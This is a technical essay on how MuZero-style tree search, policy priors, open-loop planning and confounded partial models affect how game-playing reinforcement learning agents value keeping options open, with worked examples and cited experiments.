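*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) repeats the common description of AlphaZero's search as reducing the critic's error by a factor of γ at each level. This is correct for a search that tries every action at every node and takes the maximum. Monte Carlo tree search only approaches this reduction as the number of simulations grows without limit. With 800 simulations, it may approximate the reduction well near the root but poorly a few moves down.

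But averaging reduces maximization bias when the critic is unreliable. One badly overrated position can set the value of every choice that leads to it under a maximizing backup, whereas in an average that estimate counts as only one visit. The search will then visit the position more often, but it evaluates positions further ahead each time and may expose the mistake.

### What the policy prior does to a rarely used option

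UCT, the older search method that Dyna-2 competed with, had no policy prior and had to try every action at a node before it could compare them. This takes many simulations in Go, where a full-size board has 362 possible actions. A prior lets the search skip most of them, but it can also make the search skip a good option the agent has rarely used.

Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, worked out what the PUCT rule is approximating. They show that the proportions of visits at a node track the solution to a separate problem: find the policy with the highest expected value, minus a penalty for moving away from the prior. The solution gives each action the share

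share(a) = λ · P(a) / (α − Q(a))

λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α is the number that makes the shares add up to 1. An action gets a large share if its prior is high or if its value is close to α, which is slightly above the best available value.

*Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) explains the connection simply. The solution is essentially the division of visits that gives every action the same score. Each visit lowers the bonus of the action that receives it, so a search that always takes the action with the highest score keeps evening out the scores.

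The penalty shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, and the average approaches the maximum at the same rate. In the choice after L, with equal priors and c at 1.25, the formula gives the wrong move about 8 per cent of the visits when N is 50, 4 per cent when N is 200 and 2 per cent when N is 800. The search needs about four times as many visits to halve the amount by which it undervalues the choice.

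Under the formula, a low prior should do little harm in a long search, as long as the search has the correct value for each action. For example, if the prior gives waiting only 1 per cent and settling 99 per cent, but the search already has the correct value of 10 for waiting, the formula would give waiting 89 per cent of the visits after 800 simulations.

The search can't estimate the value of waiting until it tries it. An untried action starts with a value of 0, so only its bonus can get it selected. With a prior of 10 per cent, the search first tries waiting after 39 visits to settling. With a prior of 1 per cent, it needs more than 2,100 visits, so a search with 800 simulations never tries waiting. These figures use MuZero's constants and a fixed scale on which a reward of 10 counts as 1. If the prior is zero, the bonus is always zero, so the search never tries waiting, however many simulations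 it runs.

The search therefore rarely tries an option whose prior is close to zero. This affects how it values open choices, because the prior comes from training. If an agent has rarely waited, its network probably gives waiting a low prior, and the search then has little chance to correct this. The critic-based agents in the earlier examples had the same problem with exploration in the real environment, but here it occurs in the agent's simulations, even if its model is perfect.

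AlphaZero partly remedies this by adding random noise to the prior at the root during training, so that unlikely actions are sometimes tried. The noise doesn't help the search explore options further down the tree, and it can lead to worse choices when the prior was already good.

Grill and colleagues proposed using the exact solution instead of the visit proportions. When a search finds a valuable new position, it may need many more simulations before the visit counts reflect it, while the exact solution changes immediately. In their tests on Atari games and continuous control tasks, this version reliably outperformed the original, especially with few simulations. It still needs an estimate of an action's value, so it makes better use of the valuable positions a search finds but does not guarantee that the search will find them.

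Making the prior more even is risky for MuZero. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) compared searches guided by MuZero's trained prior with searches guided by a uniform one. The uniform prior generally hurt the search more with the learned model than with the true model, except in the Atari game Breakout. A likely reason is that the learned model is less accurate for actions the agent seldom took in training. If so, the trained prior also steers the search away from unreliable predictions, and few visits and poor predictions both put a rarely used option at a disadvantage.

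### Gumbel MuZero and small search budgets

The problem is most severe when the agent has fewer simulations than actions. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three actions worth 0, 0 and 1, whose priors are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An agent that uses two simulations on the two most likely actions and takes the better one always gets 0, because it never tries the third. It would do better without searching, since drawing an action at random from the prior gets 0.2 on average.

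Their algorithm, Gumbel MuZero, changes how the agent chooses among the actions at the root:

1. It draws a random number for each action from the Gumbel distribution, a standard distribution in statistics, and adds it to the action's logit, which is the network's raw score for the action before conversion to a probability.
2. It keeps the actions with the highest totals. This is equivalent to drawing several different actions at random according to the prior, so an unlikely action sometimes gets in.
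3. It divides its simulations into rounds. In each round it gives every remaining action the same number of simulations, and then drops the worse half.
4. It plays the action that is left at the end, instead of choosing by visit counts.

To decide which actions to drop, the agent adds each action's estimated value, multiplied by a weight, to its total from the first step. The weight grows as the search makes more visits. With 200 simulations and 16 actions, for example, the search runs four rounds of 50 simulations. Each action gets about 3 visits in the first round, and each of the last two gets about 25 in the final round.

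In the three-action example, the random draw includes the good action in 49 per cent of searches. The agent almost always picks that action when it is drawn, so its average reward rises from 0.2 to about 0.49. Danihelka and colleagues prove that this way of choosing is never worse on average than following the prior, if the search evaluates the actions correctly.

*Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026), which builds on Gumbel MuZero, also lists reliable value estimates and correct backups among its assumptions. If the critic's estimate for waiting is 5 and the search stops before the later choice, Gumbel MuZero will evaluate waiting and then reject it. The method makes the agent more likely to consider an unusual option, but it doesn't improve the leaf value that the option receives.

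The effect on learning is large when simulations are scarce. On a 9-by-9 Go board, Danihelka and colleagues found that MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with 2. In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, MuZero failed with 4 or fewer, and Gumbel MuZero again needed only 2. With 400 simulations on a full-size Go board, Gumbel MuZero played as well as MuZero or better, so the change doesn't seem to hurt performance when simulations are plentiful.

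Standard Gumbel MuZero changes only how the search selects an action at the root. It keeps MuZero's selection rule at later nodes, so it still values later choices by averaging. A fuller version also changes selection at later nodes, dividing visits there according to an improved policy similar to the one Grill and colleagues derived.

A search can't list every possible value of a continuous action, such as the force to apply to a robot's joint, so an extension called Sampled MuZero draws a small set of candidate actions and searches only those. Actions outside the set get no visits in that search, however valuable they are.

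### Choices inside the tree and beyond it

The search recomputes the value of a later choice only if the choice is inside the tree, and otherwise relies on the critic. Each simulation adds one node, so 800 simulations evaluate about 800 positions, while an empty Go board allows more than 130,000 ways to play the next two moves. The search therefore explores a few promising lines deeply and the others very little. It might recompute the value of a choice ten moves ahead on one line but use the critic's estimate for a choice two moves ahead on another.

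For a simpler kind of search, which looks exactly h steps ahead in every direction, there is a bound on how much a poor critic can cost the agent. Let ε be the critic's largest error in any state. The argument has three steps:

1. The search applies h − 1 maximizing backups before the agent compares its current actions. Bertsekas (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control*, shows that each backup multiplies the largest error by at most γ, which leaves an error of at most γ^(h−1) · ε.
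2. The agent discounts these values once more when it compares its current actions. It may overrate one action by γ^h · ε and underrate the best one by the same amount, so the action it takes can be up to 2γ^h · ε worse than the best.
3. The agent may lose this much at every step. Adding up the discounted losses gives

loss ≤ 2γ^h · ε / (1 − γ)

With h = 1, this is the bound for an agent that looks only one step ahead, which *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) states as a lemma.

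The bound assumes that the model is correct and that the search covers every action at every step, averages exactly over chance events, and backs up the value of the best action. It also assumes that the agent searches again before each action. Monte Carlo tree search doesn't meet these conditions, because it skips some actions and averages over the ones it tries. MuZero's model is also approximate. The bound therefore shows what deeper search can achieve in the ideal case, but doesn't guarantee anything about AlphaZero or MuZero.

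Even in the ideal case, the bound is weak for short searches. With γ = 0.97, the factor γ^h is about 0.86 for 5 steps and 0.22 for 50. Dividing by 1 − γ makes the numbers much larger, because the agent can repeat its mistake at every step. The loss could be up to 57 times the critic's largest error with 5 steps of search, and 15 times with 50. The search would have to look 138 steps ahead to bring the bound below the critic's largest error.

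For Atari games, Schrittwieser and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.997, so 50 steps still leave 86 per cent of the error. They did not discount in board games, which makes the bound infinite and therefore uninformative. Search can still help a great deal in such games, because it may reach the end of the game, where no estimate is needed, or positions that the critic estimates more accurately. The bound doesn't reflect either benefit because it assumes the critic could be equally wrong everywhere.

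*Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) extends the analysis to imperfect models and imperfect searches. Its bound multiplies the critic's error by γ^h, but adds one term for the model's errors and another for the search's failure to find the best plan. Looking further ahead reduces the critic's term but makes the agent depend on a longer chain of predictions. A deeper search in MuZero is therefore not necessarily a better way to value an open choice, because it replaces some of the critic's errors with errors from the model.

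### When an opponent replies

In a two-player game, the opponent chooses at every other node, so the value of an open choice depends on what the opponent can do before the agent makes it.

Suppose waiting leaves the agent two good moves, worth 10 and 8, but the opponent plays first and can block one of them. The opponent blocks the better one, so waiting is worth 8. If the agent had only the move worth 10, the opponent would block it and waiting would be worth nothing.

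The second move is therefore worth 8 to the agent. Without an opponent it would be worth nothing, because the agent would always play the move worth 10. Chess players use this idea when they attack two pieces at once, since the other side can usually save only one. An opponent reduces the value of the agent's best option but can make a spare option valuable, even in a game with no randomness.

The reason is the same as for option value. The agent benefits from choosing after it has seen the reply. If it had to announce its move in advance, the opponent would simply block that move and the agent would get 0. The game version of option value replaces the average over chance events with the opponent's worst reply:

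minimum over replies of ( maximum over moves of reward ) − maximum over moves of ( minimum over replies of reward )

In the example this is 8 − 0 = 8.

Schrittwieser and colleagues note that this type of search approaches a position's minimax value, its value when both sides play their best, as the number of simulations grows. Searching deeper helps in much the same way as in the one-player case. *Simultaneous AlphaZero* (2025), which extends AlphaZero to games where both players move at once, proves that a full minimax search D levels deep reduces the critic's largest error to at most γ^D times its original size.

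With a limited number of simulations, averaging undervalues the agent's choices. It also undervalues the opponent's choices, which makes the agent's position look better than it is. Suppose the search has the opponent block the better move in 9 of 10 visits and the other move once. Even if the search values the agent's own choice perfectly, its average for waiting is 8.2, which is slightly too high.

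A low prior can make this second error much larger. If the network assigns a low probability to the opponent's best block, a short search may never try that move and would then value waiting at the full 10. As a result, the agent would keep an option open that a good opponent can take away.

A minimax value can also be too low for the opponent the agent faces. Against a player who blocks one of the two moves at random, waiting is worth 9 on average. An agent that searches for the minimax value would still value waiting at 8, so it would wrongly choose an alternative worth between 8 and 9.

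## What happens when the result of an action is uncertain?

An agent can respond to some events only after they happen, such as an opponent's reply, a roll of the dice, or the discovery of hidden information like another player's cards. Open choices have option value only because the agent can respond to events like these, so a planner can find that value only by considering plans whose later actions depend on them.

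In a closed-loop plan, later actions depend on what the agent observes along the way. An open-loop plan fixes every action in advance, so a planner that compares only open-loop plans can undervalue keeping options open, even if its model is perfect.

### What a fixed plan leaves out

Murphy gives an example from Mykel Kochenderfer in which an agent moves up or down twice. Moving down first leads to a reward of 20, whatever the agent does next. Moving up first takes it to one of two states with equal probability. In one state, moving up again gives a reward of 30 and moving down gives none. In the other, these rewards are reversed.

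Of the four fixed plans, "up, up" and "up, down" each give a reward of 30 half the time, so they are worth 15. The two plans that begin with "down" are worth 20, so an open-loop planner moves down. But an agent that moves up and sees where it has landed before picking its second move gets 30 every time. The option value of moving up is therefore 30 − 15 = 15, which the open-loop planner ignores entirely.

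*Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) gives a more everyday example. A short route has an obstacle in either its left or its right passage, and the alternative is a safe but costly route. An open-loop planner scores "enter, then left" and "enter, then right" separately, and each sometimes runs into the obstacle. It never scores "enter, then take whichever passage is open", the plan that makes the short route attractive. To include such plans, the paper defines, for each state the agent may reach, a probability distribution over the rest of the plan.

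Open-loop planning most undervalues actions whose only benefit is information. Suppose the agent could give up a little reward to learn which passage is open before it sets out. This may be well worth doing in a closed-loop plan, but an open-loop planner never does it, because the information cannot change any later action and the lost reward gains nothing.

### Why replanning comes too late

Many controllers for robots and industrial processes use model-predictive control. As *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes it, the controller computes an open-loop plan for a limited number of steps, carries out only the first action, observes the result and plans again. It can therefore respond to surprises, and it often works well even with an inaccurate model.

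In Kochenderfer's example, such a controller would make the second move correctly, because by then it would have observed its position. If a gust of wind pushed it up at the start, it would collect 30. But at the first step it compares 15 with 20 and moves down, which leaves it no further choices. It makes this mistake because it calculates the value of moving up as if it would not replan.

A longer plan can even be worse than a shorter one. Suppose the controller has a critic that learned the optimal values through Q-learning, and uses it to value the state where a plan ends. A one-step plan that moves up ends in one of the two uncertain states, and the critic values both at 30, so the controller moves up. A two-step plan continues past those states with a fixed second move, so the controller again values moving up at 15. The one-step plan gives the right answer because the critic's training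 took the maximum over actions separately in each state.

Murphy lists PlaNet (the predecessor of Dreamer) and TD-MPC among the agents that plan with the cross-entropy method. This method draws many action sequences at random, keeps those with the best predicted results and draws new ones that resemble them. Each sequence is fixed in advance, so the planner misses the option value of choices within the plan. It can still account for the value of choices after the plan ends if it has a critic to estimate that value, as TD-MPC does.

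Engineers also use closed-loop versions of model-predictive control. The survey *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes scenario trees, which branch for different possible outcomes and have a separate action at every node. In Kochenderfer's example, the tree would have one second move for each of the two states, so planning with it would find the value of 30.

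The difficulty with a full scenario tree is its size. With ten decisions and two possible observations after each, the tree contains 1,023 actions, while a fixed plan contains 10. *A Pontryagin Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which develops learning methods for open-loop control, says fixed plans are widely used partly because the planner needs one action per time step instead of one for every state.

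A compromise that takes less computation is to decide in advance what form the reaction will take. The controller might plan a path and add a correction proportional to how far the system has drifted from it. This suits a drone in gusty weather. It is less useful when the system may later have to choose between two very different routes, because a small correction to one route doesn't turn it into the other.

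### A model that learns from good decisions

MuZero may undervalue open choices when results are uncertain, as model-predictive control does. Its search chooses again at every node of the tree, but its dynamics function predicts only one next hidden state for each action. Each node therefore represents a sequence of actions without the observations that would follow them, so the search compares fixed sequences.

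Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues (2020) showed in *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* that such a model can also make an open choice look far better than it is. In their FuzzyBear example, an agent visits a forest and meets either a teddy bear or a grizzly bear, with equal probability. It can then hug the bear or run away. Hugging the teddy bear gives a reward of 1, hugging the grizzly gives −0.5, and running away gives 0. A second version, AvoidFuzzyBear, also lets the agent stay at home for a guaranteed reward of 0.6.

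An agent that decides in advance to hug whatever it meets gets

½ · 1 + ½ · (−0.5) = 0.25

An agent that looks first, hugs the teddy and runs from the grizzly gets

½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = 0.5

The other fixed plan, to run, is worth 0, so the option value of the forest is 0.25. The agent should still stay at home, because that is worth 0.6 and going to the forest is worth 0.5.

Now suppose the agent learns a model that predicts the reward for "visit the forest, then hug" without any information about the bear. The training data come from the agent's own past visits, during which it could see the bear. Let q be the probability that it did the right thing, so that it hugged a share q of the teddies and a share 1 − q of the grizzlies. The two bears are equally common, so a share q of all its hugs went to teddies. The average reward after a hug was

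q · 1 + (1 − q) · (−0.5) = 1.5q − 0.5

The more often the agent acted correctly in the past, the more its model overestimates the value of the forest. If the agent acted at random, q is 0.5 and the model predicts 0.25, which is correct for a fixed plan. If the agent was right 90 per cent of the time, the model predicts 0.85, and if it was always right, the model predicts 1. A planner that uses this model will leave home once q exceeds about 0.73.

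The prediction accurately describes the data, since the reward was close to 1 on average when this agent hugged a bear. The planner's mistake is to expect the same reward if it decides to hug before seeing the bear, because that decision doesn't affect whether the bear is a teddy or a grizzly. Statisticians call the bear a confounder because it influences both the action and the reward but is missing from the model. Rezende and colleagues compare this mistake with a medical model that learns that leaving hospital makes patients healthier.

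A "partial model" leaves out part of what the agent observes, and MuZero's is a notable example. Designers use partial models because predicting every future observation, such as a full camera image, is slow and wastes effort on irrelevant detail.

The return from past behaviour is a weighted average of the mean rewards that followed each action. A planner with a confounded model picks the action with the highest mean reward, so for a single later choice its estimate is never below that return. If the past behaviour was already the best possible, the estimate exceeds the true value of reacting unless every action the agent used had the same mean reward.

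The settle-or-wait example meets this condition, so the error doesn't show up there. Both of its signals lead to a payoff of 10, so a model trained on competent behaviour predicts 10 for either move, which happens to be what a reacting agent gets. The error doesn't show up in Kochenderfer's example either, since a payoff of 30 is possible in both uncertain states. In the forest example, the right response has a payoff of 1 for one bear and 0 for the other. The model predicts 1, as if the agent could choose which bear to meet.

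Bad behaviour distorts the model in the other direction. If the agent had hugged only grizzlies, the model would predict −0.5 for hugging, and the planner would value the forest at 0, the reward for running.

### Using the agent's own intention as a signal

One solution is to train the model on random behaviour, which breaks the link between the bear and the action. But a random agent rarely reaches interesting situations in a complex environment, so this takes an enormous amount of data. Another is to predict the full observation, with the costs that partial models were meant to avoid. Rezende and colleagues instead add one small piece of information to the model, which can be the action that the agent intended to take:

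1. While it collects data, the agent looks at its situation and forms an intended action. Occasionally it replaces this with a random one, for exploration. It records both the intended action and the action it took.
2. The model learns how often the agent forms each intention after a given sequence of events. It also learns what follows each combination of intention and action.
3. During planning, the model treats the intention as a chance event. The planner chooses a separate action for each intention that might occur.

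In the forest, an agent that always acts correctly intends to hug half the time and to run half the time. When it intends to hug, the bear must be a teddy, so the planner hugs and gets 1. When it intends to run, the planner runs and gets 0. The average is 0.5, which is the true value of reacting. The planner can infer from the intention what the agent would have seen, so it can compare closed-loop plans without predicting what a bear looks like.

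This value depends on how much information the agent's intentions carry about the bear. If its past intentions were random, they carry no information about the bear, and the planner falls back on the fixed plan, worth 0.25. To do better, the agent would have to improve its choices in the forest and then retrain its model on the new data. Intentions that were always wrong are as useful as ones that were always right, because the planner can do the opposite.

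The table compares the resulting choices, and adds a case where staying at home pays only 0.4 and visiting the forest is therefore correct.

| How the agent values the forest | Value | Choice if home pays 0.6 | Choice if home pays 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacting to the bear, accurate model | 0.5 | Home | Forest |
| Fixed plan, accurate model | 0.25 | Home | Home (wrong) |
| Fixed plan, confounded model from perfect behaviour | 1 | Forest (wrong) | Forest |
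| Model with intentions, from perfect behaviour | 0.5 | Home | Forest |
| Model with intentions, from random behaviour | 0.25 | Home | Home (wrong) |

Without the occasional random actions, the data would contain no case where a competent agent hugged a grizzly, so the model could not learn what hugging one leads to.

### What the experiments found

Rezende and colleagues tested the confounded and corrected models in both background and decision-time planning. In their Dyna experiment on AvoidFuzzyBear, the data came from an agent that visited the forest half the time and chose the right action there with probability 0.9. They then used each model to train a new policy entirely on simulated experience. The policy trained with the confounded model earned less than 0.6, although it was predicted to earn more. The policy trained with the corrected model earned the full 0.6, as predicted. The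 results come from 50 runs.

The decision-time planner used expectimax, a search that takes the maximum at the agent's choices and the average at chance events. It searched three levels deep, through a choice, a chance event and another choice. Only the confounded model failed, consistently leading the agent into the forest. It misled the agent only when the search went at least three levels deep, because a shallower search stops before the hug and relies on a value learned from real visits.

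This is one of the few experiments that directly test how an agent values an open choice, since the agent has to weigh the forest, where it will have a later choice, against a certain reward. It shows that recomputing a value can make it less accurate. A critic trained on the competent agent's real returns would value the forest at about 0.5, and the agent would stay at home, but a deeper search with the confounded model replaces that estimate with one near 1. The Dyna result shows that storing values doesn't prevent this error if the agent derives them from the same model.

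The problem also appeared in larger environments, though the evidence on option value is less direct there. In MiniPacman, a small maze game with ghosts that move partly at random, Rezende and colleagues trained all the models on data from the same policy. Planning with the confounded model led to visibly lower rewards with both expectimax and Monte Carlo tree search. With the corrected model, tree search found a much better policy than the one that produced the data.

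Rezende and colleagues also built a three-dimensional maze with food placed at random on the left or the right. The corrected model predicted food in about half of its simulations, which was the right rate, while the confounded model predicted it too often. Later in training, as the policy became more deterministic, the corrected model also began to predict food too often. They addressed this by keeping some random exploration in the data.

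### Why MuZero suffered less than expected

MuZero coped surprisingly well with AvoidFuzzyBear in spite of its confounded model. For this test, Rezende and colleagues raised the probability of a teddy to 55 per cent, so reacting was worth 0.55 and staying at home was still best. They examined the search trees and found several reasons:

- The network's value for the state just after entering the forest is correct. It is an average over real visits, and no later action has yet distorted it. This value is below 0.6, which discourages the search from going further into the forest.
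- The policy prior can steer the search away from the misleading branch. If grizzlies are more common than teddies, running is the more likely action, and the search spends fewer visits on hugging.
- Because the search averages the values it finds, it takes many simulations to dilute the correct one.
- In versions of the search that include chance events, the extra branches make the tree shallower. The search then relies more on the correct value near the root.

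All of these limit how much the search uses the faulty part of the model. Extra simulations in this case give more weight to the error, which counts against the idea that more search gives a sounder value. The protection also depends on the alternative. If the agent has a good stored value and a strong prior for it, the agent may never examine the misleading branch, but nothing in MuZero's training corrects the branch itself.

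### Chance nodes in Stochastic MuZero

A more thorough solution is to give the search a model that can represent several outcomes of the same action. *Vector Quantized Models for Planning* (2021) did this by compressing future observations into a small set of discrete codes, so that tree search could branch over observations as well as actions. *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (Antonoglou et al., 2022) introduced Stochastic MuZero, which builds this idea into MuZero.

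Stochastic MuZero splits each transition in two. The agent's action first leads to an "afterstate", the situation after the action but before any chance event. In backgammon, this is the board after a player has moved and before the opponent rolls the dice. A chance outcome then turns the afterstate into the next state. Guei (2023), in *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048*, lists the two functions that this adds to MuZero's three. One predicts the afterstate that follows an action, and the other predicts the afterstate's value and the probability of each chance outcome. The dynamics function now takes the afterstate and a chance outcome, and predicts the reward and the next state.

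The search tree alternates between decision nodes, where the search picks an action with MuZero's usual rule, and chance nodes, where it draws an outcome according to the predicted probabilities. In the forest, the chance node would lead to a teddy branch and a grizzly branch, each with its own decision node. The search could then choose to hug in the teddy branch and run in the grizzly branch, and its estimate for the forest would approach 0.5 as the visits concentrated on the better actions.

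The agent also has to learn what the possible outcomes are. During training, an encoder network takes the observation that followed an action and assigns it one of a fixed set of codes, and the model learns to predict how likely each code is. Julian Schrittwieser, one of the developers, reports in a blog post with the same title as the paper (2022) that the model learned a single outcome in Go, which is correct for a game without chance, and 21 outcomes in backgammon, the number of distinct rolls of two dice.

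These codes prevent confounding only if they capture whatever the agent reacts to. If one code stood for both bears, the search would again have a single decision node after the forest, and data from a competent agent would again link hugging with teddies. Rezende and colleagues similarly warn that models that group observations into clusters may still be confounded if the clusters lose information.

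Chance nodes also split the search budget among the possible outcomes. If the search visits a backgammon afterstate 800 times, each non-double roll gets about 44 of those visits and each double about 22. The search has only that many visits to find the best move at each decision node below, so averaging will undervalue the later choices more than it would in a game without dice.

According to the paper's summary, Stochastic MuZero matched or exceeded the best existing results in a set of games that included 2048 and backgammon, and played Go as well as standard MuZero. In 2048, a puzzle, the player slides numbered tiles together and a new tile then appears at random. Schrittwieser writes in his post that the new agent strongly outperformed MuZero at 2048. In backgammon, Stochastic MuZero beat the Grandmaster setting of the program GNUbg with a much smaller search than GNUbg's, which covers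 several million positions per move on average.

Stochastic MuZero does not hold the record for 2048, although Schrittwieser describes its result as better than that of earlier programs, which had the game's rules built in. Guei puts its average score at about 510,000 points, while an earlier program by Wojciech Jaśkowski averaged 609,104 and Guei's own reached 625,377. Both of those programs used simpler learning methods, though their designs were more specialized for the game. Stochastic MuZero's score is still impressive because it had to learn its model.

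The score gap between MuZero and Stochastic MuZero in 2048 is more relevant to option value, because the player chooses each slide after seeing where the last tile appeared. Such a gap would be expected if MuZero misjudges choices that depend on chance. However, a model that predicts one outcome per action also makes other errors in a random game, such as misjudging which boards are likely, and the scores do not show which errors cause the gap.

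### Training values when outcomes differ

Random transitions also bias the value function that MuZero learns and uses in its search. *λ-models* (Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2023) proved that MuZero's training method causes this bias even if the model has exactly the right probabilities.

The reason is that MuZero's training can compare a prediction of one outcome with a record of another. Training runs the model forward from a recorded situation and moves the network's value for the predicted state towards a target. That target is the recorded reward plus the discounted value of the real state that came next. In a deterministic environment, the prediction and the record describe the same events, but in a random one, the model may predict a teddy when the record contains a grizzly.

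Suppose meeting the teddy is worth 1, meeting the grizzly is worth 0, and the model samples its bear independently of the one in the record. Whichever bear it predicts, the target is 1 half the time and 0 the other half. Training minimizes the squared error, so it moves the values of both bears to 0.5. This keeps the average over the two bears correct but removes the difference between their values.

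The value of keeping a choice open depends on that difference. Suppose the agent could leave the forest for a reward of 0.3 after seeing the bear. With the correct values, it would stay if the bear was a teddy and leave if it was a grizzly, so the forest would be worth (1 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.65. If it used 0.5 for both bears, it would never leave and would value the forest at 0.5, missing the 0.15 that the option to leave adds. This is an extreme case. Voelcker and colleagues note that the bias depends on how much the values of the possible next states vary, so MuZero may still do well in some random environments.

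One experiment compared MuZero's loss with a related one, IterVAML, on a simulated humanoid learning to run, with increasing amounts of noise added to its actions. IterVAML takes its value targets from the model's own predictions, so the value and its target refer to the same simulated events. With little noise, neither method's performance dropped. At the highest noise level, the agent with MuZero's loss did no better than a baseline whose model training ignored values, while the IterVAML agent's performance fell less. None of these agents used tree search, so the experiment is evidence about MuZero's training, not its planning. It also measured only the reward for running, not the value of any particular choice.

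Voelcker and colleagues also proved a result in favour of deterministic models. Under certain continuity conditions, there is always a single next state whose value equals the average value of the states that might follow, and IterVAML can in principle learn to predict it. In the forest example, this state would be an imaginary bear with a value of 0.5. A model that predicts this bear gives the right value for entering the forest, but a search that continued from it would have to choose one action for both real bears. A model can therefore predict average values accurately and still be unable to support a closed-loop plan.

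In their view, Stochastic MuZero improves the planning but does not reduce the bias in the value loss. This may be too pessimistic. Stochastic MuZero's encoder takes its chance outcomes from the observations that followed, so during training the model should predict a grizzly when one was observed. If the codes for these outcomes capture the differences that matter, the predicted state and its target would describe the same outcome, and most of the bias should disappear. The humanoid experiment did not test this because it did not include Stochastic MuZero.

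## Does training store the results of search after all?

AlphaZero and MuZero build a search tree to choose a move and then discard the tree. But they also record a summary of each search and train their networks to reproduce it, which is known as distillation. So an agent that recomputes values before every move also stores values, many of which come from earlier searches.

### What the networks learn from each search

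Training repeats four steps:

1. The agent searches from its current position and picks a move according to the visit counts.
2. It records the position, each move's share of the visits, and the rewards that follow.
3. Training moves the policy prior towards the recorded shares and the critic towards a value target.
4. The agent plays its next games with the updated networks, which guide its next searches.

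Researchers call this pattern expert iteration, a name from 2017 work by Thomas Anthony and colleagues. The search is a slow but strong expert, and the network is a faster apprentice that learns to imitate it. A better apprentice then makes the search stronger. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) adds that the search improves on the current policy only if its value estimates are accurate enough.

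In board games, the value target for every position is the final outcome of the game. The critic therefore learns to estimate how well the agent will do if it keeps searching before every move. Without search, the network would usually do worse than the critic predicts.

For Atari games, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave MuZero a different value target:

z = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ⁹r₁₀ + γ¹⁰ν

Here r₁ to r₁₀ are the next ten real rewards, and ν is the value the search computed at the position ten steps later. The discount factor is 0.997, so ν keeps 97 per cent of its weight. The critic learns to predict the agent's rewards over ten steps of actual play, plus the search's estimate of the value of everything after that.

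The settle-or-wait example shows how option value gets into these targets. Suppose a new agent responds to the signal by coin flip, so its critic values waiting at 5, less than the 6 for settling. In a training game it waits, sees L, and runs a search of 50 simulations. By Grill and colleagues' formula, about 92 per cent of the visits go to the matching move. If the agent draws its move in proportion to the visits, it earns 10 in 92 per cent of such games, so the critic's target averages 9.2. The policy prior for matching also rises from 50 per cent towards 92. With that prior, the next search gives the wrong move about 1 per cent of the visits, and the average outcome rises to about 9.9.

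The outcome target contains no maximum over later actions, so the critic learns option value only through better play, as in Dyna-AHC, and here the better play comes from search. After this training, even a one-step search from the start finds a leaf value of 9.9, and the agent waits without searching past the signal. As with the other critics, this works only if the agent waits in some of its training games.

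In any single game, the outcome after the signal is either 10 or 0. *A0C* (2018), which adapts AlphaZero to continuous actions, describes such outcomes as unbiased but noisy targets, and takes its value target from the root of the search instead. In the example, a search value would be close to 9.2 every time. But a search value passes on any errors in the model and the old critic, while an outcome depends only on what happened.

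Researchers have tried other targets. Willemsen, Baier and Kaisers, in *Value targets in off-policy AlphaZero*, evaluate a family of them, including one with "greedy backups". *Combining Off and On-Policy Training in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives MuZero additional targets from the games it simulates during search, which helped in a small gridworld but did less well in a pole-balancing task. *Belief Embedding Tree Search* (2026) combines real rewards with the search values of all the later positions in a stretch of play.

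A critic may not need tree search to learn good values, though. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, trained a critic with one-step maximizing backups, adapted for two players. Their agent made random moves 30 per cent of the time in training, but its targets always used the best move. Their critic was substantially more accurate than AlphaZero's on games such as Connect Four and 7-by-7 Hex, where perfect solvers supply the true values.

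This fits the idea that outcome targets reflect mistakes and luck in the training games, but the two methods also choose their moves differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Search was still useful for choosing moves. On Othello and 9-by-9 Go, an existing AlphaZero-style program played better when its search used the new critic's leaf values.

### Searching old positions again

A recorded search becomes outdated as the networks improve. Schrittwieser and colleagues addressed this with a variant, MuZero Reanalyze, that searches old positions again with the latest networks. The new visit counts serve as the policy target in 80 per cent of training updates.

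The value target benefits less. It is computed without a new search, from five recorded rewards and an estimate from a recent copy of the critic. Suppose an old episode shows the agent waiting, seeing L and choosing R, for a reward of 0. A new search would put most of its visits on L, which would correct the policy target. But the value target for that position would still be 0, because the recorded reward hasn't changed. The critic therefore partly learns what the agent's old behaviour was worth. Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the value target only a quarter of the weight of the other targets, as one of several changes meant to reuse more data without overfitting the critic.

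With 200 million frames of experience per Atari game, MuZero Reanalyze reached a median score of 731 per cent, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 100. The best model-free agent in the comparison reached 431 per cent. This is strong evidence that the whole system learns efficiently from limited data, but it does not separately measure how much the repeated searches contributed.

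### How strong are the networks without search?

If training stores what search finds, the networks should play well without search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested this in chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They compared AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same method, with and without search. They also trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the values that the chess engine Stockfish computes by searching.

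The table gives their tournament ratings on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means an expected score of about 91 per cent. The puzzles are chess positions with a known winning sequence.

| Player | How it chooses a move | Rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Policy network alone | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero | Value network alone | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
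| Leela | Policy network alone | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela | Value network alone | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Transformer | Predicted value of each move | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish | 50 milliseconds of search per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

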